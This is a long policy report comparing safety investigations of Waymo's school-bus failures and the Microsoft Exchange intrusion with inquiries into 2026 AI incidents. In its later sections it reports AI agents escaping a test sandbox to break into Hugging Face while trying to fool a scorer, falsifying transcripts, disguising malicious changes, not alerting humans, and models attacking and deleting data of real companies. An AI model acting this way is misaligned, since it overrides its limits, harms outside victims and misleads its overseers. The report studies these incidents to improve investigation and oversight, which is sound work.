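Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports its collisions quickly. After one of its cars struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. Waymo said the child had minor injuries. Both federal agencies are investigating.

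A more persistent problem was that Waymo's cars were driving past school buses that had stopped for children. Because the cars hit nobody, Waymo had no crashes to report under the Standing General Order. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025, only after a media report about a car in Atlanta.

That December NHTSA sent Waymo a 12-part demand, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). For each incident, Waymo had to provide the exact software version, the video, any remote-assistance recordings and a reconstruction showing the car's planned path beside the paths it had predicted for other road users. Waymo also had to explain the system's decisions and hand over its internal analyses, including drafts. The demand amounted to extensive grey-box access, since NHTSA did not ask for the driving software itself. NHTSA still needed Waymo to interpret much of what it received. An investigator with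 similar powers over an AI agent could demand its transcript, tool calls and version history.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traced the problem to one software release in August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo designs its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Waymo's engineers identified this in October.

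A later incident that the NTSB is investigating may have had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) draws on video evidence, and the bus had its own cameras. Waymo and the school district are parties to the investigation. The board has not yet determined the cause. It later added a March incident to the case, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

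### One recall for every car

An ordinary recall depends on owners taking their cars to a dealer, and some never do. A software recall can avoid that step. All 3,067 affected Waymo cars had the faulty release, so Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect. It sent them corrected software between 5 and 17 November 2025. Waymo owned every car, so it had no customers to notify. When it decided on 2 December to conduct a recall, every car already had the fix. Tesla sends updates to cars that customers own, and in December 2023 it recalled about two million this way to strengthen checks on drivers' attention.

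Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but it refused because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, which suggests the fixes were not sufficient. The update may have fixed the fault Waymo identified but left other causes of illegally passing school buses, including mistakes by remote assistants. NHTSA is still investigating the causes.

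A recall can also restrict where cars drive until a fix is ready. Waymo limited driving in bad weather after finding that its cars might enter floodwater, and in June it restricted freeway driving because they might enter closed construction zones. In November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some had entered closed freeway lanes, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). It issued a second recall that day over cars failing to stay stopped for police hand signals.

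### Cars and general-purpose models

Waymo is an unusually easy company to investigate because it is both developer and deployer. It writes the software, owns the cars, employs or contracts the remote assistants and receives the data, so NHTSA can send one demand to one company. In the earlier example of the financial advisory firm, an investigator would have to send separate demands to the developer and the firm. The developer could replace the model but not repair the firm's scaffolding.

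Carmakers with poor data links are a closer comparison, because they may not hear about a crash until a customer complains, just as an AI developer may not hear how its model failed in somebody else's product. NHTSA can name 106 companies in an order. A similar order could name the main AI developers, but naming perhaps a million deployers would be impractical, so the order would have to define which deployers must report and when. A collision is a fairly clear trigger for a report, but NHTSA's order still missed the school bus incidents. AI failures such as bad financial advice or an unauthorised tool call would need a definition that companies could apply without long arguments over whether harm had occurred.

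NHTSA's power to compel repairs also depends on the software's purpose. Under federal law, automated driving software counts as motor vehicle equipment, so the agency can treat an unreasonable safety risk in it as a defect and order a recall. A general-purpose model may draft letters for one deployer and transfer money for another, and no US agency has equivalent authority to recall it across all its uses.

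## The Cyber Safety Review Board: an NTSB for software that did not last

From 2022 until January 2025, the US Cyber Safety Review Board investigated failures in general-purpose software, but only those involving cybersecurity. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, with the NTSB as the model, and it was established in February 2022, according to MeriTalk. It was part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose cybersecurity agency, CISA, managed and funded it.

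### Members and cases

The Cyber Safety Review Board had 15 members in January 2024, all with other jobs. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) lists 12 who took part in that inquiry. Eight were officials from DHS, CISA, the NSA, the FBI, the Justice and Defense departments and two White House offices. The other four worked for a bank, Verizon, a cybersecurity nonprofit and a policy organisation, but served in a personal capacity.

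The secretary of homeland security announced the Microsoft review on 11 August 2023, and the board dated its report 20 March 2024, a little over seven months later. That is quick by the NTSB's standards, but the board completed only three reviews in roughly its first two years.

The first review dealt with a flaw in Log4j, an open-source component that software makers around the world had built into their products. The second dealt with Lapsus$, a criminal group that extorted well-known companies and government agencies. Tarah Wheeler, who runs a cybersecurity company, was one of three witnesses at a January 2024 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). She summed up the advice in both reports as installing security updates and using better multifactor authentication, which her profession already knew.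 She wanted the board to trace where each organisation's procedures had failed, as an air crash investigator would.

John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for 80 large technology companies, thought Log4j was an obvious case to review. The council's members had more doubts about the Lapsus$ review, which examined a group of attackers instead of a single incident and repeated recommendations that others had already made. The review still had some effect, since a Federal Communications Commission task force cited it when advising mobile carriers on SIM swapping, a fraud in which a criminal gets a carrier to move a victim's phone number to another device.

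### How one customer caught the Microsoft intrusion

In May 2023 a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government began reading email on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. It got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, among them the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

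The State Department's security team, not Microsoft, noticed something odd on 15 June in the way the department's mail was being read. The next day an alert rule the team had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The rule used the MailItemsAccessed log, which tracks access to mailboxes, to compare the applications opening them with the usual pattern. It had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have passed for normal, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

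The State Department could see that log because it had bought Microsoft's G5 licence for government agencies, which included a premium auditing product. Customers without that product could not see the log, and few if any of the other victims had it. Access alone was not enough, because the log is so large that few organisations analysed it in detail, and the State Department's rules drew on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access. Similarly, an AI deployer could be the first to see a model misbehave, but only if its contract includes the right logs and somebody reads them.

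### What the other customers could not see

The Commerce Department learned from Microsoft on 23 June that it had been hacked, a week after the State Department had raised the alarm. Microsoft then switched on the premium log for Commerce, but the log recorded only activity from that point on. Microsoft had not collected the earlier data because Commerce had not been paying for it. The department also asked for logs that Microsoft's internal teams used to monitor attackers, but received only part of what it needed for a complete assessment. Microsoft initially told Commerce that the hackers had taken data on 21 June, but later logs indicated that they first gained access on 6 June.

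British investigators had similar trouble. None of the British victims had the enhanced logs, so the country's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. Following Microsoft's initial advice, it wrongly suspected that the attackers were stealing login data from phones and other devices, and it spent two days collecting as many of those devices as possible.

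CISA tried to reproduce the attack. It could not forge a login without the stolen key, but it copied the remaining steps and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving traces in the MailItemsAccessed log. Any customer with that log therefore had a way to find them. Microsoft's start date for the intrusion, 15 May, is uncertain because the company normally kept logs for 30 days and the hackers may have been active earlier.

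Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, and law and contracts limited what it could tell the government about them without their consent. Some people mistook its warnings for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email telling him to change his password looked fraudulent, so he changed it without using the link. He learned what had happened when the FBI contacted him a month later.

### The stolen key

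When someone logs in to a cloud service, the service issues a token, a piece of data that proves who the user is. The provider signs each token with a secret key, and its systems accept any token with a valid signature. Anyone who steals the key can therefore forge tokens for other people's accounts.

Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or broken into devices. On 26 June it discovered that they were making their own tokens with a key it had created in 2016. Microsoft had meant to retire that key in March 2021. It used to replace such keys by hand but stopped after the process caused a major outage in 2021, and it had no system to warn staff that a key was too old. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it open business and government accounts too. Together, the key and the flaw gave the hackers access to essentially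 any Exchange Online account.

Microsoft never established how or when the hackers had obtained the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including a theft by an insider and a quantum computer powerful enough to break its encryption, and assigned teams to test each one. Nine months later the work was still going on. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft lacked the logs and other forensic data needed to settle the question. It was also unclear whether the hackers had taken other keys.

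Microsoft had given its customers a more reassuring account. In a blog post on 6 September 2023, it wrote that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a snapshot of a program's memory saved when it fails. The snapshot had supposedly reached a less protected network, where the hackers could reach it through an engineer's account. Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the board in November but did not correct the post, and told the board that the errors were "not material". The board disagreed, because customers relied on the post to judge whether Microsoft had fixed the flaw. When the board pressed further, Microsoft replied that explaining its thinking about updating its public statements would disclose privileged legal advice. It corrected the post on 12 March 2024, eight days before the date on the board's report.

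This is the best evidence that the board was useful. Microsoft's customers could not check the crash dump story themselves, and the company had been slow to withdraw it.

### What Microsoft changed

By 3 July 2023 Microsoft had revoked the stolen key, fixed the flaw that let consumer keys open other accounts and replaced other signing keys. These repairs protected every customer at once. In November, during the review, Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. It also changed its security leadership and, shortly before the report, stopped reserving detailed logs for customers who paid extra. Customers and the press were also putting pressure on Microsoft, so the board cannot take all the credit for these changes.

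The board still judged Microsoft's security culture inadequate and the intrusion preventable. It reached the second conclusion partly by interviewing Microsoft's competitors. Google, for example, used tokens that it recorded in a database at issue where possible, so that it could recognise a forgery. Each safeguard that the board recommended was already in use at at least one major provider, which made it difficult to argue that they were impractical. An AI investigator could make similar comparisons, although there are only a few frontier developers and their practices might not vary much.

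The report contained 25 recommendations. The board wanted Microsoft's chief executive to publish a plan for security reforms with specific deadlines. It asked all cloud providers to give customers logs of access to their data at no extra charge and to keep those logs for at least six months. It wanted CISA to check every year which safeguards the large providers had adopted and to publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer.

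None of this was binding. Robert Joyce, who had represented the NSA on the board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he saw "significant effort by Microsoft" to improve its basic security. But his post is from April 2024, too soon after the report to show whether its recommendations had worked.

### The argument over independence and subpoenas

The January 2024 hearing was two months before the Microsoft report, so the witnesses' complaints about simple advice apply only to the first two reviews. Their objections to the board's structure stayed relevant longer.

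Wheeler said that if the NTSB worked like the board, the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and Delta's chief revenue officer would investigate crashes. However respected the board's members were, they had neither the time nor the freedom to investigate thoroughly. She wanted an independent civilian agency with full-time investigators, and complained that outsiders could not see how the board got its members or chose its cases.

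Private members could also gain from an inquiry into a competitor. None of the 12 participants in the Microsoft review worked for a rival cloud provider. A conflict could have arisen when the board later took up a series of intrusions at telecom companies, but the member from Verizon had left by then. Potomac Officers Club's *DHS, CISA Name New Cyber Safety Review Board Members* reported the change in membership. Officials had conflicts too, because CISA and the FBI both responded to the Microsoft intrusion and both had a representative on the board that reviewed the response.

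Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, replied that a board whose members had no possible conflicts would know too little about the systems it examined. He suggested a core of full-time members, with substitutes of similar expertise for anyone who had to step aside. The NTSB's party system is a similar compromise between independence and expertise.

The board could not compel anyone to give evidence. Wheeler thought the useful answers often lay "three layers deeper" than what companies volunteered, but she opposed giving the board subpoena power as it stood, because its private-sector members could use that power against competitors. Miller feared that subpoenas would make companies see CISA as an adversary. He also argued that Congress should wait for CISA's rules under a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Herr answered by comparing an incident report to the label on a folder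 whose contents an investigation has to supply.

### The 2023 proposal

DHS had already proposed a way to deal with several of these objections in CISA's draft statute, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*. The bill provided for a permanent staff and up to 20 members, split almost evenly between officials and outsiders. Two-thirds of the members could vote to open a review without waiting for the president or the secretary. Outside members would have to stay out of any case in which their employer had a financial interest. They would also need security clearances, a requirement Wheeler opposed because so few experts have them.

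Under the draft, the board would first ask for evidence. If the answer was inadequate, it could issue a subpoena if two-thirds of the members voting approved. Outside members could not vote on subpoenas. Regulators could not use material that a company volunteered to take action against it, litigants could not use the material in court, and the public could not obtain it under freedom of information laws. Subpoenaed evidence would not get the same protection, so a company would have good reason to answer the first request. The board could not subpoena government agencies, even though a review might need to examine how those agencies had responded.

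Supporters of the voluntary approach could point to the Microsoft review. Microsoft gave the board extensive briefings and written answers, and the board believed the company had answered every question as well as it could. Microsoft also disclosed its 46 hypotheses and admitted that its public explanation was wrong. A subpoena could not have produced logs that Microsoft had never kept, and it might not have overcome the company's claim of legal privilege.

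That is only one case, though, and it was unusual because the US government is a large customer of Microsoft and its officials were among the victims. A company that depended less on government business might have refused to take part. The public also had to take much of the evidence on trust, because many of the report's footnotes contain only the word "Anonymized". The NTSB, by contrast, keeps a public docket that lets outsiders examine the facts.

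Congress did not pass the proposal, which would still have left the board inside DHS. The secretary would have continued to appoint the members and could have published only parts of a report.

### An unfinished inquiry

On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, DHS ended all memberships on its advisory committees, including the board, according to SecureWorld (2025). The acting secretary's memo, quoted in SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*, cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". Because the order covered several committees, it was not necessarily a judgment on the board's work.

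The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that had broken into major US telecom companies. A dismissed member told Axios that the inquiry was at an early stage (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). Katie Moussouris, who had left the board the previous spring, expected that any successors would have to start from scratch. The dismissed member also said the board had taken a few years to learn how to run an investigation, experience that left with its members.

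A former adviser to two other DHS committees argued in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that the dismissals broke with past practice and would produce committees that told the department what it wanted to hear. But John Strand, a telecom consultant quoted in Communications Daily's *Trump Administration Fires Board Working on Salt Typhoon Investigation* (2025), thought the intrusions called for a top-to-bottom review and probably a "reboot" of national cybersecurity.

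In February 2025, Troy Edgar, the nominee for deputy secretary, told senators that DHS would re-form the board "at the right time", according to Cybersecurity Dive. DHS had not done so by late May, when a group of senators demanded the board's immediate return in a letter released by the Office of Senator Warner (2025). DHS does not appear to have appointed a new board since. In late 2026, members of Congress introduced bills to create successors that would also cover AI, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) and *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

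## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: an outside inquiry by consent

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. DHS had dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board eighteen months earlier. Three outside researchers carried out the main independent inquiry, with OpenAI's consent.

### How two companies found the same intrusion

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. It had turned off some of its product safeguards to measure what the models could do without them, and relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. The agents first reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that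 OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier but had not understood them.

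| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | | Staff trace a security alert to ExploitGym agents; on-call responders advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | | Responders discover that agents have gained administrator control of an internal service, and take it offline |
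| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 13 July | Cuts off the intruders | |
| 16 July | Discloses the intrusion | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | | Receives an alert about unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and makes the connection |
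| 21 July | | Discloses that its models were responsible |

OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The takeover its staff discovered on 5 July would probably count as a control incident under the federal guidance published that October. An investigator with a mandate to examine such incidents could have opened a case six days before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems.

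### The terms of the inquiry

OpenAI came under pressure to explain itself almost immediately. According to Fortune (2026), it promised a public technical report and a review with outside advisers that its own Safety and Security Committee would oversee. Hugging Face published a detailed forensic account on 29 July. OpenAI had released much less by then, as the headline of Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) suggests.

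That same day OpenAI reached an agreement with METR, which had just published its ideas about how outsiders should investigate such incidents. METR sent two staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, joined them under a contract with METR. They set out the terms and results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

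Six of the agreement's seven questions resembled ones METR had already proposed: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark, ExploitGym, had contributed to the misbehaviour. The answer could shift some responsibility to ExploitGym's developers, but the question was fair. The developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the benchmark's target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had been given one of these programs.

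OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the investigators valued at about $400,000, to analyse the evidence. The investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

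The agreement did not allow the team to examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident, its planned repairs, the events of May, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued until 19 July.

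### Three visits, and what each one changed

The original plan allowed for a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received about 200 more after asking for a broader set. OpenAI also gave them 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, but only late on the last day. They warned in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

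On 3 August the outside investigators sent OpenAI a detailed request for more data, and offered to carry on without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying the full set would take substantial extra time to assemble, and invited them back on 5 and 6 August to work with what they had.

During the second visit, the team found a way to measure how much was missing from the transcripts. An agent had written each message on the board, so its transcript should show it writing that message. The investigators drew 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and found transcripts showing an agent writing only three of those 15. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and reached a similar conclusion, that the transcripts captured roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

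OpenAI then invited the team back for a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This brought their total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and matched six more to an agent in the set. They estimate that the transcripts cover slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

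The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated. They would have missed this if they had kept to the original schedule. They could check whether the transcripts were complete because they had the message board as a separate record. An investigator who receives only one set of logs, chosen by the company, cannot make that check.

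The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions, showing only roughly when each agent started and finished. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved.

### Why the agents did it

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the test answers before the break-in, within hours of finding one another. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained an answer and fail them for cheating, though OpenAI had not set up any such check. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been looking for information about the scorer so that they could fool it. Early accounts had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers.

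OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few held back from a particular step on ethical grounds, but this rarely made much difference. The team searched every transcript for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

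The finding about motive matters for prevention because a company that thought its agents wanted the answers might have hidden the answers more carefully, which would have done little good here. Hugging Face could not have learned the motive from its own logs, because the evidence was in the agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI held.

The evidence for it is mixed, though. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, but 89 also showed an interest in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The team's software, which assigned each agent one main motive, labeled about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or earlier records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

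### Using one suspect to investigate the others

The team had far too much material to read. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments models use to process text. Even at an average of only one million tokens each, a person reading full time at 250 words a minute would have needed about 30 years to read them all.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators checked what they could. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

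The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change as a harmless test, and the analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested the first might have overstated the problem because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying to them, but they could not rule it out.

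They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done the work by hand in six days. A public board would face the same choice. It could reduce the risk by using models from a different developer, or several models that check one another, but only if the company under investigation had to give those models access to its transcripts. The board would also have to pay for the computing time. $400,000 is a lot for a small agency to spend on one case, and accepting the computing time as a gift from the company under investigation would create a conflict of interest.

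### What METR wanted and what it got

METR had published a list of the access that a thorough inquiry would need, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it. METR thought such an inquiry could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

| What METR had asked for | What the team got at OpenAI |
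|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, most of them missing a small part |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, since the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
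| For the deepest inquiries, retraining with parts of the data removed | None, for the same reason |

This generous grey-box access suited questions about what the agents had done, but it left out the items that could explain why a model behaves in a certain way. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and it told the team that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant the investigators could not rerun the test with, say, only solvable tasks to see whether the agents still cheated. A rerun is still possible because OpenAI kept the model's weights in restricted storage.

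The training history also contained leads that the team had no mandate to pursue. OpenAI said it had trained the research model while agents already had an unauthorised message board and a route to the internet. A researcher at the company told the investigators that agents had learned in training to cooperate with each other in certain cases. Either fact could help explain why hundreds of agents joined in so readily.

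### Three accounts of one attack

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day METR and Redwood published their inquiry. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares the two with Hugging Face's forensic account from July.

Hugging Face's account drew on evidence from its own systems and included specific lines of code. The company counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. It was well placed to show what the intruders had done on its servers, but it could not see what had happened inside OpenAI.

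OpenAI's report is 37 pages, compared with 91 for the outside inquiry, and is less technical than Hugging Face's. It has the widest scope, from the first misuse of an internal service in May to the repairs in late July, and is the main source for the warnings OpenAI missed. But it omits the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents, and the company did not answer Forlini's question about this. Wijk and colleagues describe the instructions only in general terms.

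The accounts support each other on some points. For example, Hugging Face reported that it cut off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts match. But the outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was not part of their job. The report's admissions about missed warnings are fairly credible because they embarrass the company, but its favourable claims need more checking. OpenAI wrote that the safeguards in its products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe, and the investigators had agreed not to assess this.

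OpenAI hired outside experts, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. It retained them to assist its lawyers, which can help a company keep experts' work out of later lawsuits. The public learned of their conclusions only through OpenAI's own report.

OpenAI acknowledged that the outside team's assessment had informed its own analysis. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it updated in September, the company says it first saw the incident mainly as a security problem. It now attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks, and still considers it the most severe such case it has found.

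### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress asked about several matters that the agreement had excluded. On 10 August, 29 House members led by Greg Casar sent OpenAI 23 questions, in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). They asked whether anyone had warned the company, when it could have stopped the agents, and how often its models had exceeded their authorised limits in the past year. They also requested the prompt and the agents' reasoning, and asked OpenAI to publish the logs. OpenAI's technical report appeared two days after the 24 August deadline. It answered some of the questions about timing but did not contain the prompt.

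Publishing all the logs would have been risky because they contained working attack methods and other people's credentials. A public investigator could have examined them confidentially and published what mattered.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, then opened his own inquiry. He said OpenAI's decision to keep testing after it had detected problems was reckless, and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. His request was not a subpoena, and The Next Web notes that such letters often produce documents that don't answer the questions. It considers the most useful questions to be why OpenAI restarted the tests in July, who authorised this, and whether anybody had passed on the May warning.

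Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve evidence, which an airline would already have been required to do. Forty-two attorneys general opened a broader investigation.

### Was it independent?

Jackson and Ford (2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying" in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. Some critics went further and argued that nobody in another industry would call such an inquiry independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the data and computing power, and commented on successive drafts. It could also decline to invite METR next time.

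The investigators knew that their work might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and they wrote that this influenced their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in some places after feedback from OpenAI. They still stood by their substantive claims and believed the exercise "sets a strong precedent".

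They had some protection against censorship. The report had to open with a statement of whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides could not agree how to describe. According to the statement, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions marked in the text. Those redactions include details of how OpenAI trained and used the research model. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100.

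OpenAI's behaviour during the inquiry also counts in METR's favour. The company twice extended the visit and confirmed with a larger sample that its first sets of transcripts were badly incomplete. A company intent on controlling the result would have been unlikely to do either. Consent also made the inquiry fast. The team started work eight days after OpenAI's disclosure and published four weeks later, while the Cyber Safety Review Board took about seven months to complete its Microsoft review.

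The findings about the agents therefore deserve a fair amount of trust, despite the doubts about the AI tools. The critics have a much stronger case about OpenAI's own conduct. An independent investigator would have asked why the company resumed testing on 7 July and whether its repairs were adequate, but these investigators had agreed not to ask. In the Alaska Airlines case, by contrast, the NTSB was free to fault both Boeing and the FAA, and neither helped edit its analysis.

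Because the inquiry's scope was restricted, the team could not examine whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. In September, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten other sites that the company had not disclosed, according to The Next Web. By then, separate incidents involving agents from Anthropic and Meta had also become public, as Common Dreams noted.

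Consent was also easier to get here than it would be after most failures of a deployed product, because OpenAI, like Waymo, was running a system it had built itself. If a separate company had deployed the system, either the developer or the deployer could have refused.

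## Anthropic's inquiries into its own models, and evaluators placed inside the labs

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic began on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by the next day had found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside organisations. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first of five posts in three months about what its models had done. By September Anthropic had withdrawn part of that first post.

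### The July account

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found the intrusions in six of them. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, and the prompt stated that the model had no internet access. But the test environment, supplied by a contractor, Irregular, was still connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

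Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and carried on after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 outside systems ran in the hour or so before it was taken down. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it then settled on the view that everything was simulated. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's systems and stopped once it concluded that they were real.

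Anthropic mainly blamed the test set-up. The models had been told they were offline, so they assumed, "arguably reasonably" in the company's view, that the real systems were simulated. Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. It was also cautiously encouraged that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped.

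### What changed by September

On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two faults in the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic published the full revision on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

A fourth intrusion dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Anthropic had used an AI agent to save time searching for the relevant transcripts, and the search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found those runs in August while assembling material for an outside review that METR was preparing.

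Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found no other incident of similar or greater severity. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic decided what counted as severe and its own model did most of the reading.

Anthropic also changed its explanation, now saying it thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on and had been reckless about possible harm. It conceded that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude had written. When Anthropic re-ran the research model from points in the transcript, the model kept attacking on most attempts, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic also reported in the September post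 that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of the real company's records, which it had not mentioned in the July post.

### Why outsiders could not have corrected it

Anthropic needed experiments to find its mistake. In one, it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately and asked whether the evidence came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the items probably real. During the run, the model had clearly said so in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the signs, but not while it was working on the task.

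Another experiment altered the transcript just before the model committed to its plan, then let it continue. Stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live system stopped it from following the original plan, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

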